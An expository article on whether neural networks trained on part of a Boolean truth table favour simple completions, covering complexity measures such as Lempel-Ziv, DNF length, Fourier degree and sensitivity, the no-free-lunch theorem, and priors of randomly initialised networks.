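# Do neural networks choose the simplest rule when they see only part of a Boolean function?

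## Completing a truth table from some of its rows

A Boolean function is a rule that takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit. Two examples are "return 1 if most of the bits are 1" and "return the first bit". There are only 2^n possible inputs, so the entire rule fits in a table with one row per input, called a truth table. Two formulas with the same truth table represent the same function.

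Neural networks can learn Boolean functions from examples. A researcher trains a network on some rows of a target function's truth table, then compares the network's outputs with the target's on the remaining rows. The training rows don't determine the remaining ones, because a vast number of functions fit the training rows and differ elsewhere. Networks still get many of the remaining rows right when the target is simple. A common explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to end up at simple functions among all those that fit. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) likens this tendency to Occam's razor and notes that it can help or hurt. It helps when the desired rule is the simplest one that fits the data, but hurts when a simpler shortcut fits the training examples and fails elsewhere.

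The puzzle extends beyond Boolean functions. Modern networks often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and on the older textbook view they should fit those examples but predict new ones badly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) use Boolean functions as a model system for this problem, much as physicists use the Ising model for magnetism. Boolean functions suit this purpose because every input can be listed, the experimenter can choose how complicated the target is, and the number of rules that fit the examples is known exactly.

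### Three bits, five rows

Take n = 3 and call the bits x1, x2 and x3, from left to right. The training set, meaning the rows that the learner receives together with their outputs, is 000→0, 001→0, 010→0, 101→1 and 110→1. Rows 011, 100 and 111 are missing. A completion is a full truth table that agrees with every training row. Each missing row can hold a 0 or a 1, whatever the other two hold, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 completions. All eight have a short description (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1):

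| Completion | 011 | 100 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| majority | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 AND (x2 XOR x3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 AND NOT (x2 AND x3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 OR (x2 AND x3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly two 1s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 XOR (x2 AND x3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Copy x1" and "majority" fit the five rows equally well, but they give opposite answers on 011 and 100. Most people would probably guess "copy x1".

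*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) defines a Boolean completion as any function that agrees with the specified rows and takes arbitrary values on the rest. Circuit designers call the unspecified rows "don't-care" rows and may fill them in however makes the circuit smallest. A learner does not have this freedom, because the target has a definite value in every row and the learner is tested on the missing ones.

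### How a network arrives at a completion

The perceptron, the simplest network, has an adjustable weight for each input bit (w1, w2 and w3) and one further adjustable number, b. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Weights (1, 0, 0) with b = −0.5 give "copy x1", (1, 1, 1) with b = −1.5 give "majority", and (2, 1, 1) with b = −2.5 give "x1 AND (x2 OR x3)". Each of these settings reproduces all five training rows.

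No setting gives "x1 AND (x2 XOR x3)", because the perceptron's sum would have to be positive on 101 and 110 and not positive on 100 and 111, yet the two pairs of sums have the same total. The same argument rules out "exactly two 1s", and a similar one rules out "x1 XOR (x2 AND x3)". A perceptron can therefore produce five of the eight completions.

Larger networks place layers of such units between input and output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a network with one hidden layer of n + 2^(n−1) + 1 units can express every Boolean function of n bits, which means 8 units for three bits and 72 for seven.

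So the limits of what a large network can compute do not explain which completion it learns. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which exclude some solutions, from soft inductive biases, which leave every solution available but favour some over others. The perceptron's inability to compute XOR is a restriction bias, whereas whatever steers a wide network towards "copy x1" has to be a soft one. Here, inductive bias means whatever makes a learner favour some completions over others that fit the data equally well.

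Training begins with random initialisation, which sets every weight to a random value, typically drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The untrained network already computes some Boolean function, but one unrelated to the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the weights. At each step, it takes a few training rows, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, calculates how that error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The network has reached zero training error once its output, rounded to 0 or 1, is correct on every training row.

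At that point the network computes one of the completions. Training didn't use the missing rows, so the network's outputs for them depend on the starting weights, the architecture and the path that SGD took. A second run from new random weights may end at a different completion. Researchers therefore want to know the probability that training ends at each completion.

### Guessing without a preference

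With n = 7 inputs, the truth table has 128 rows, so there are 2^128 possible Boolean functions, about 3 × 10^38. If the training set contains 64 of the rows, 2^64 completions remain, about 2 × 10^19.

Suppose a learner picks one of the possible completions uniformly at random. In any given missing row, half of the completions have a 0 and half have a 1, so the learner is wrong there with probability 1/2, whatever the target is. Over 64 missing rows it makes 32 errors on average, and large deviations are rare. Only about one completion in 26,000 agrees with the target on 48 or more of those rows. Mingard and colleagues included this unbiased learner in their experiments for comparison, and it did no better than chance on the unseen half of the table.

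(Some papers count errors over the whole truth table rather than over the missing rows. For a learner that fits its 64 training rows exactly, 50% error on the missing rows is 25% error on the table, so figures from different papers need care.)

The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning reverses this argument by letting the learner have any preferences among functions, but assuming that every Boolean function is equally likely to be the target. For any fixed set of training rows, every learning algorithm then has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the missing rows. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the short proof. If all functions are equally likely, the output in a missing row is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even after the learner has seen the training rows, so any guess is wrong with probability 1/2.

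Counting errors in the three-bit table shows the same thing. Suppose a learner always answers "copy x1", and each of the eight completions is the target once. The learner makes no errors on one target, one error on each of three targets, two errors on each of another three, and three errors on the remaining one. It averages 1.5 errors on the three missing rows. A learner that always answers "majority" gets the same counts, as does one that always answers "exactly two 1s".

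A preference for simple completions therefore cannot improve average accuracy over all targets. In the supplement to their paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain that for n = 7, a network that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. They observed this on parity, the function that indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Because complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, accuracy only slightly below chance on the complicated functions can offset large gains on the simple ones.

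How much this result matters depends on the assumption that all targets are equally likely, and there is good reason to reject it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, go further and argue that the uniform distribution amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They still accept the theorem's implication that every procedure that maps data alone to conclusions must have some inductive bias. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the targets that occur in the world. On that reading, a simplicity bias is useful to the extent that the targets people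 care about are simple, which mathematics alone cannot establish.

### Which rows are missing

Counting completions takes no account of where the gaps are, and their position can matter a great deal. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with four bits, 16 rows and the target "copy the first bit". Imagine a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits. If the training set is the first eight rows in numerical order, the first bit is 0 in all of them, and so is every output. The simplest function that fits is then very likely "always 0", which is wrong on every one of the eight missing rows. If a coin toss for each row decides whether it goes into the training set, the learner will very likely find the target and make no errors. Tosses that happen to leave out all eight rows beginning with 1 have a chance of only 1 in 256. (The authors add that for so small a table "simplest"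 depends on the programming language that defines it, an effect that fades once there are more than about a thousand inputs.)

Both cases have the same target and learner, and about the same number of training rows. When rows are missing at random, the training set is a fair sample of the table, so a simple rule that fits many training rows has been tested many times. When a whole region is missing, the rule is untested there, and "always 0" fits every training row.

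*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies learning when a whole region of inputs is missing from the training data. One example is a majority vote among three voters in which the first two never both vote against. Two of the eight rows are absent, so there are four ways to complete the table. More data of the same kind would not help, because the training set already contains every row that can occur. Since there is no sampling error, the answers on the absent rows depend entirely on the learner's bias. The learner may still favor simple completions, but there is much less reason to expect the simplest one to be correct.

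### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule gives a compact way to describe a learner that has preferences and also fits its data exactly. It needs three ingredients. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability of a function f before any training rows arrive. For a network, it is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. The likelihood, P(S|f), is the probability of the outputs in the training set S if f is the true rule. A Boolean function either matches all the rows or fails on at least one, so the likelihood is 1 or 0. The posterior, P(f|S), is the probability of f once the training rows are in:

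P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Applying the rule means removing every function that contradicts a training row, then rescaling the probabilities of the remaining functions so that they add up to 1. The ratios between those probabilities stay the same as in the prior. For example, if "copy x1" and "majority" both fit the five rows, and "copy x1" was three times as probable before the rows were seen, it is still three times as probable afterwards.

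Suppose, with invented numbers, that "copy x1" has a prior of 0.03 and the seven other completions have 0.01 each. Then P(S) is 0.10, the posterior of "copy x1" is 0.3, and each of the others has a posterior of 0.1. If "copy x1" is the target, a learner that draws from this posterior is right on each missing row with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A preference of this size would be useless on a larger table. With 64 missing rows there are 2^64 completions, and a function a billion times as probable as each of the others would still have a posterior of only about 1 in 18 billion. To account for good predictions on seven bits, a bias must be far stronger than that or favour a large family of functions that mostly agree with the target.

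One can sample from this posterior directly, though slowly, by drawing new random weights for a real network until it fits every training row. This method is guess and check. SGD instead adjusts the weights in gradient steps, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that it reaches each completion with the same probability as guess and check does.

That leaves the empirical question of whether networks favour simple completions strongly enough to matter against such numbers. The cause of any such preference is also disputed. It may come from the prior, which depends on the architecture and the way the initial weights are drawn, or gradient descent may add it during training. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, finds that both contribute, with a strong bias in the random weights that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, strengthens.

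The remaining difficulty is defining "simple". Paren surveys definitions that range from the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary to the length of the shortest computer program. He finds no consensus among them, though he expects most to agree outside specially constructed cases. Measures of simplicity can disagree even on functions of three bits. "Copy x1" depends on one variable and "x1 AND (x2 XOR x3)" on three, so "copy x1" is simpler by a count of variables. The order reverses under a measure that treats functions with mostly 0s or mostly 1s as simpler, because "x1 AND (x2 XOR x3)" outputs 1 on only two of the eight rows and "copy x1" on four. The claim that networks choose the simplest completion can be tested only with a specified measure, and that measure has to predict which completion the network will pick.

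## Ways to measure how simple a Boolean function is

Most measures of simplicity depend on how the function is written. A Boolean function can be written as a program, a column of 0s and 1s, a logical formula, a circuit or a polynomial, and a function that is short in one form may be long in another. Other measures count how often the output changes when input bits flip.

### The shortest program

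The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints its truth table. Parity has a low value, because a program only has to count the 1s in each input and check whether the count is odd. Most functions have no such short program. There are 2^128 functions of seven bits but fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a program that short. The rest need programs of at least 118 bits, which is almost as long as the 128-bit truth table itself.

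Kolmogorov complexity reflects any regularity that a computer could exploit, so many authors treat it as the ideal, but no algorithm can compute it. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a short description, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but there is no general method for showing that a shorter program doesn't exist.

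The value also depends on the programming language, though Mingard notes that switching languages changes it by at most a fixed constant. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for a table of 128 rows it can be as large as the differences we want to measure.

### The column of outputs

Researchers therefore use computable substitutes. The main one in Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, is Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm of 1976. List the inputs in numerical order and write their outputs as one string of 2^n characters. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and ends a "word" as soon as the characters since the last cut form a sequence that hasn't occurred before. Repetitive strings produce few words. The score is

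K_LZ = log2(length) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2

with the value log2(length) for a string of all 0s or all 1s.

For n = 7, "copy x1" gives a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The first word is "0", the second is the other 63 zeros and a 1, and the third is the remaining 63 ones. Reading the string backwards also gives three words, so the score is 7 × 3 = 21. Majority has ten words in each direction and scores 70, while parity has thirteen and scores 91. Mingard finds that random functions score roughly 2^n, which is 128 here.

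The order of the rows isn't part of the function, but it affects the score. Listing the 64 inputs with an even number of 1s first turns parity into 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which lowers its score from 91 to 21. Relabelling the bits also changes the score. "Copy x4" gives alternating runs of eight 0s and eight 1s and scores 28, while "copy x1" scores 21, although the two functions differ only in which bit they copy. Valle Pérez and colleagues regard the effect as negligible for simple orderings such as the numerical one. Mingard argues that a full description of the function has to include the ordering, so an elaborate ordering only moves complexity from the string into the instructions for reading it. Sorting the rows by parity is an example of this.

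LZ complexity also detects only some kinds of regularity. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that a compressor treats a string of the digits of π as random, even though a short program generates it.

A cruder measure counts the 1s in the table. If p is the fraction of rows with output 1, the entropy is

−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

which is 0 for a constant function and reaches its maximum of 1 when half the outputs are 1s. It is very easy to compute, and the order of the rows has no effect on it. It also takes no account of where the 1s are. "Copy x1", majority, parity and a random arrangement of 64 ones all have entropy 1.

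To test whether this matters for learning, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on targets with an entropy of 1. They drew 64 training examples with replacement from the 128 rows. The error over the whole table still varied considerably between targets, and tended to be larger for those with higher LZ complexity. The balance of 0s and 1s therefore can't account for all the differences in how well networks learn.

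### Formulas and circuits

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x2 or NOT x2. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals. A function's DNF length is the smallest number of literals in any DNF formula that computes it. "Copy x1" has length one. "x1 AND (x2 OR x3)" becomes (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), which has length four, counting x1 twice.

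The Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds short formulas of this kind. It starts with one term for every row whose output is 1, so the rows 101, 110 and 111 each give a term with three literals. When two terms differ only in whether they negate one variable, the algorithm merges them and drops that variable. Here 101 and 111 merge into "x1 AND x3", while 110 and 111 merge into "x1 AND x2". When no more terms can be merged, it selects a smallest set of terms that covers every 1 in the table.

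For parity, no rows can be merged. Flipping any bit changes the output, so two rows with output 1 never differ in just one bit. With seven bits, each of the 64 rows with output 1 keeps its own term of seven literals, for a total of 448. This is far longer than the 128-bit truth table. Mingard sees this as a defect, because a measure based on compression should never give a function a complexity much higher than the length of its table. He considers fixing it by counting terms instead of literals and doubling the result, which gives parity exactly 128. He still uses DNF length for much of his work, because it corresponds to the size of the weights in one type of network he studies.

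A function and its negation can also have different DNF lengths. The function (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) OR (x5 AND x6) has six literals. Its negation needs 24, because it has eight terms of three literals, one term for each way of choosing a false variable from every pair. Negation swaps the 0s and 1s in the function's output table, which leaves the entropy and the LZ complexity unchanged.

DNF length and LZ complexity differ more sharply when the output column repeats a pattern. If the column repeats "0100", the function depends on only the last two input bits, and its DNF needs just two literals for any n. Mingard compares this with a column that repeats "01001", cut off where the table ends. The table's length is a power of 2, which five doesn't divide, so a few input bits can't determine the output and the DNF length grows steeply with n. The LZ complexities of the two columns grow at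 similar rates.

Circuits can be much shorter than DNF formulas, because a gate can reuse the output of earlier gates. For example, a chain of six XOR gates computes the parity of seven bits. Each XOR can be built from four AND, OR and NOT gates, so 24 of those are enough. The circuit size of a function is the smallest number of gates needed to compute it, and it depends on which kinds of gate are allowed. Finding the smallest circuit is very hard in general.

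### Polynomials

Degree measures how many variables a function combines at once. It is easiest to define after rewriting 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, for both inputs and outputs. A product such as x1x3 then equals +1 if an even number of the two bits are 1s and −1 otherwise, so every product of variables is a parity. As O'Donnell and Tan (2012) show in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, every Boolean function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of such products:

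f(x) = Σ_S c_S × (product of the x_i with i in S)

The sum, called the Fourier-Walsh expansion, runs over all sets S of variables, including the empty set. The product for the empty set is 1. The coefficient c_S is the average, over all 2^n inputs, of f(x) times the product of the variables in S. It equals the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity of S, minus the fraction on which it disagrees.

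"Copy x1" is simply x1. The other two expansions below are longer:

majority = ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3

x1 AND (x2 XOR x3) = ½ + ½x1 + ½x2x3 − ½x1x2x3

The degree is the number of variables in the largest product with a non-zero coefficient, so it is 1 for "copy x1" and 3 for the other two. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, so each square is the share of the function's weight on that product. Majority has three quarters of its weight on single variables and one quarter on the product of all three.

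The degree doesn't depend on how much of the weight is on the highest-degree terms. The AND of seven bits and the parity of seven bits both have degree 7. For parity, all the weight is on the product of all seven variables, while for AND that product has a coefficient of 1/64 and so holds only 1/4096 of the weight.

Degree also depends on the arithmetic. O'Donnell and Tan point out that if bits are written as 0 and 1, and addition follows the rule 1 + 1 = 0, parity is the sum of its variables and has degree 1. AND still has degree 7 in that arithmetic. Parity therefore has high degree only with real-number polynomials, which are the kind meant here.

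### Flipping input bits

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Parity changes with every flip, so for seven bits its average sensitivity is 7. "Copy x1" has an average of 1, because only flipping x1 changes the output. The AND of seven bits changes only when a flip leads to or from the input of all 1s. There are seven such flips in each direction, so the average over the 128 inputs is 14/128, or about 0.11.

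The influence of a variable is the fraction of inputs for which flipping that variable changes the output, and the influences add up to the average sensitivity. In a majority vote of seven variables, flipping one changes the output only if the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of 64 cases. Each influence is therefore 0.3125, and the average sensitivity is about 2.19.

Influence connects sensitivity with the polynomial. The influence of x_i equals the total weight on products that contain x_i. The average sensitivity is the sum of the influences, which counts the weight on each product once for every variable in it. It therefore equals the average size of the products, weighted by their shares. Degree is the size of the largest product, however small its weight, so AND can have the highest possible degree but an average sensitivity close to 0.

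An average does not show how sensitivity varies from input to input. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) instead count how many inputs have each level of sensitivity. For seven-bit majority, 58 inputs have sensitivity 0 and 70 have sensitivity 4. "Copy x1" has a lower average, but every one of its inputs has sensitivity 1. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues show that this difference matters for transformers, the networks behind language models. The critical sample ratio, a related measure in the comparison by Valle Pérez and colleagues, is the fraction of inputs with at least one neighbour that has a different output. It is 1 for both "copy x1" and parity.

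Functions with few 1s also have low average sensitivity, however irregular they are. If the outputs are 1 on four randomly chosen rows out of 128, the average sensitivity is at most 0.44, less than half that of "copy x1". Such a function is close to "always 0", but describing it exactly means specifying the four rows. Friedgut's theorem extends this idea to closeness to a function of few variables. In the version given in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026), a function with average sensitivity I agrees with some function of at most 2^(O(I/ε)) variables on all but a fraction ε of inputs. For example, the AND of seven bits depends on all seven variables, but it differs on only one row from "always 0", which depends on none.

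Noise stability measures the effect of flipping several bits at once. It compares a function's output on a random input with its output on a noisy copy, made by flipping each bit independently with probability δ. The noise stability is the probability that the two outputs match minus the probability that they differ. Each product of k variables contributes its weight multiplied by (1 − 2δ)^k, so large products contribute little. With δ = 0.1, "copy x1" has a stability of 0.80 and seven-bit parity only 0.21. Haris and colleagues prefer noise stability to average sensitivity partly because it extends more naturally to inputs that aren't bits. However, it requires a choice of δ, and nearly constant functions always score well on it, as they do on average sensitivity.

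### Franco's measure and his simulations

Optimal circuits are hard to find, so Leonardo Franco looked for a measure of complexity that he could calculate directly from the truth table. The first term of his measure, introduced in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* (Franco, 2001), is C1, the fraction of input pairs one bit apart whose outputs differ. C1 equals the average sensitivity divided by n. For two bits, AND has a C1 of 0.5 and XOR has a C1 of 1.

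A second term, C2, is the corresponding fraction for pairs two bits apart. For parity it is 0, because flipping two bits restores the original output. Parity has the highest possible score of 1 on C1 alone, where random functions score about 0.5, but both score about 1 on C1 + C2. Franco constructed eight-bit functions with C1 + C2 totals of up to about 1.3 by using parity in some regions of the table and its negation in others. In *The influence of opposite examples and randomness on the generalization complexity*, Franco and Anthony (2003) describe C2 as measuring, in a sense, a function's randomness or lack of structure.

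Franco tested C1 on all 65,536 functions of four bits. For each function he trained a network with seven hidden units on eight of the 16 rows, used four more to decide when to stop, and tested it on the last four. Four test rows are too few to measure accuracy reliably for any one function, but the averages for groups of functions show that accuracy tends to fall as C1 rises. Accuracy was 100% for the two constant functions, 88% for the 96 functions with C1 between 0.1 and 0.2, 65% for those between 0.3 and 0.4, and 46% for the 34,092 functions between 0.5 and 0.6. For the 96 functions between 0.8 and 0.9 it was 35%, well below chance. Parity and its negation were an exception at 50%, but Franco gave this little weight because it rests on two functions. The average over all functions was 50%, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

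Franco then trained networks on eight-bit functions, including all 512 whose output depends only on the number of 1s in the input. In networks with 2 to 29 hidden units, accuracy again fell as C1 rose. But functions from different families could have the same C1 and different average accuracies. When he added C2 to the measure, two randomly generated families had similar accuracies at the same complexity, though the functions that depend only on the number of 1s still differed somewhat. In the four-bit experiment, adding C2 only reduced the average standard deviation in accuracy among functions of similar complexity from 0.238 to 0.230.

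These simulations were an early sign that networks learn some functions much more easily than others, and that a simple count predicts which. They are weaker evidence about which completions networks choose, because Franco measured the complexity of the target function, not of the function the network learned. Very large networks seemed to help only on functions with C1 below 0.3. Franco thought this might be because adding units creates many more weight settings for simple functions than for complex ones.

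### Where the measures disagree

Four of the completions from the three-bit example already produce different rankings:

| Completion | Number of 1s | LZ complexity | DNF length | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy x1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| majority | 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3) | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| x1 AND (x2 XOR x3) | 2 | 10.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

"Copy x1" is the simplest completion by DNF length, degree and average sensitivity. It ties with "x1 AND (x2 OR x3)" on LZ complexity, which is a coarse measure for a string of only eight characters. "x1 AND (x2 XOR x3)" is the simplest by number of 1s, because it adds none to the two in the five training rows. A learner biased toward few 1s would put a 0 in every missing row, and would disagree with "copy x1" on 100 and 111.

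With seven bits the differences are larger (the last column uses δ = 0.1):

| Function | Number of 1s | LZ complexity | DNF length | Degree | Average sensitivity | Noise stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| copy x1 | 64 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| AND | 1 | 17.5 | 7 | 7 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| majority | 64 | 70 | 140 | 7 | 2.19 | 0.66 |
| parity | 64 | 91 | 448 | 7 | 7 | 0.21 |

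AND is simpler than "copy x1" by four of these measures and more complex by DNF length and degree. Parity is the most complex function, or tied for most complex, in every column, yet it has a very short program and a short circuit. If networks avoid complex functions, they should therefore avoid parity if "complex" means high sensitivity, but not if it means requiring a long program.

The choice of measure can also change the answer on missing rows for a more realistic target. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) considers a function of four bits, written as ±1, where x1 selects which pair of bits to multiply. If x1 = +1 the output is x2x3, and if x1 = −1 it is x3x4. Suppose x2 is always +1 in the training data. The rule "multiply the pair that x1 selects" fits, but so does the rule "return x3 if x1 = +1 and x3x4 otherwise". The original rule may have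 the shorter description, since it performs the same operation in both cases. When each rule is expanded as a sum of products, the alternative has more of its weight on small products, although the largest product in both expansions has three variables. The two rules disagree on half of the inputs with x2 = −1.

An experiment on simplicity bias is therefore a test of a particular measure, and many experiments can't distinguish one measure from another. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network 10^8 times and compared LZ complexity, entropy, formula size, C1 + C2 and critical sample ratio on the resulting functions. The measures all correlated with one another, so a network biased towards low values of one will usually appear biased towards low values of the rest. Functions such as AND, parity and the repeating "01001" pattern are more informative, because the measures rank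 them differently.

The timing of the choice of measure also matters, because a researcher who has seen which completion a network picked can often find some definition of simplicity that favours it. Mingard discusses an extreme case, which ranks all functions by how often a randomly initialised network computes them and defines a function's complexity as the logarithm of its rank. The network then prefers simple functions by definition. The ranking also changes with the architecture, and he concludes that no single ranking of complexity holds for all learning systems.

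## Which functions a network with random weights computes

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the Boolean function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, because a small change to the weights usually leaves every output unchanged. Each function the network can compute therefore fills a region in the space of weights, and the prior P(f) is the chance that random weights land in the region for f. Researchers can estimate P(f) without training data or gradient steps by drawing random weights many times, recording the truth table each time, and counting how often each table appears.

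For a perceptron with two inputs, the size of each region is easy to calculate exactly. If w1, w2 and b each take a random value between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, the probabilities are:

| Function of two bits | P(f) for each |
|---|---|
| always 0, always 1 | 13/48 |
| copy x1, copy x2, and their negations | 2/48 |
| OR and its negation | 2/48 |
| x1 AND NOT x2, x2 AND NOT x1, and their negations | 2/48 |
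| AND and its negation | 1/48 |
| XOR and its negation | 0 |

In the two-input case, the number of conditions a function places on the weights is a misleading guide to how much of the weight space it fills. Each row of the truth table requires a certain sum to be positive or not. A commenter in a forum discussion of this research noticed that three of these four conditions imply the fourth for AND and OR, while the constant functions and the functions that copy or negate one bit need all four. This seems to count against a bias towards simple functions, because more conditions might suggest a smaller region. But the commenter then calculated three of the volumes and found that "always 1" fills more than a quarter of the space. The three conditions for AND are hard to meet together because each weight must be too small to outweigh a negative b alone, while the two together must be large enough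 to do so.

The table still only weakly supports simplicity bias. Copying a bit is no more likely than OR, and AND is half as likely as OR although the two have the same DNF length and average sensitivity. With only 16 functions, complexity can't vary much.

### The first counts

Researchers began to study learning in this way in the late 1980s, using networks of logic gates. *Learning, Generalization, and Functional Entropy in Random Automata Networks* (Goudarzi, Teuscher and colleagues, 2013) describes the early experiments. Patarnello and Carnevali (1987) trained gate networks by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer harmful changes as it goes on. They measured how often a network that fitted all its training examples was also right on every other input. Van den Broeck and Kawai (1990) counted how many networks compute each function, a number they called the function's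 phase volume. Some functions were far more common than others, and each function's probability changed little once the networks passed a minimum size. They suggested that this unevenness was the key to the networks' ability to generalise.

Schwartz, Samalam, Solla and Denker turned such counts into a prediction in *Exhaustive Learning* (1990). A network that is right on a fraction g of all inputs fits m randomly chosen examples with probability g^m, so the examples eliminate poor networks much faster than good ones. The average accuracy of the networks that survive m examples is

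(average of g^(m+1)) / (average of g^m)

where both averages run over the random networks before any training. Suppose one random network in a thousand computes the target and the others are right half the time. After ten examples, about half of the surviving networks compute the target. The whole learning curve follows from the distribution of g at the start.

Changing the architecture changes how likely random weights are to compute each function. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) describes learning as reducing the architecture's entropy, a measure of how widely its probability is spread over functions. In simulations, connecting each hidden unit to only part of the input lowered the entropy before training, and the trained networks generalised better.

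Gate networks don't share all the biases of neural networks. Goudarzi and colleagues repeated the early experiments using a genetic algorithm and networks of 50 gates, each with two inputs. These networks learned parity, and the fraction of the truth table they needed fell as the number of input bits rose. Parity is easy to build from such gates because XOR is one of them.

*Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, an early paper by Denker, Schwartz and colleagues, reports that a network with more resources than it needs does not arrive at the symmetric, local solutions that humans seem to prefer. This suggests that such networks do not find simple solutions, but it is compatible with a bias towards simple functions, because a network with untidy weights can still compute a simple function.

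### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions in a far larger space. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output, with 2,001 adjustable numbers in total. They checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven bits, then sampled up to 10^10 random settings of the weights.

Some functions appeared repeatedly in those 10^10 draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat would be less than 1 in 10^18. The estimates of P(f) covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size could reveal, and a power-law fit to the counts suggests that the full range is about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution rather than a uniform one made very little difference to the overall pattern.

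Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled the weights 10^8 times and found that all the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity. The highest probability at a given complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. They obtained similar plots when they measured complexity by formula size or with measures based on flipping input bits.

These counts cover only the most probable functions, and nearly all of the 2^128 functions never appeared. A function that appears once in 10^8 draws gets an estimated probability of 10^-8, but its true probability may be much lower, so the researchers left such functions out of their plots.

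Even if individual simple functions have a high P(f), a random draw may not usually give a simple function, because there are many more complex ones. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions and halves the probability of each, every level of complexity is equally likely. This would still differ greatly from picking functions uniformly at random, where almost every draw is close to maximally complex.

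### Why probable functions have short descriptions

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as LZ complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on f. This b is unrelated to the perceptron's b. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about a thousand.

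The argument behind the bound shows that anyone can describe a probable function briefly. Start with a description of the architecture and of the rule for drawing weights. From these, a program can go through every weight setting, to some finite precision, evaluate the network on all inputs, and list the functions with their probabilities. It can then give every function a codeword, using short codewords for probable functions and long ones for improbable functions. A standard code gives f a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. The codeword and the description of the network together identify f, so

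K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + length of the network's description + a constant

where K(f) is now the true Kolmogorov complexity. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant). The bound is informative only if the network's description is short compared with that of a typical function. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this holds for large n, because the length of the network's description grows only with the logarithm of n, while a typical truth table needs 2^n bits.

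The bound comes from Levin's coding theorem, which concerns a general-purpose computer running random programs. On such a computer, any function with a short program is also likely to be computed, because short programs are likely to be drawn. A neural network's weights are not a program in a general-purpose language, so a function with a short program can occupy only a tiny region of weight space, or none. For example, no choice of weights makes a perceptron compute XOR.

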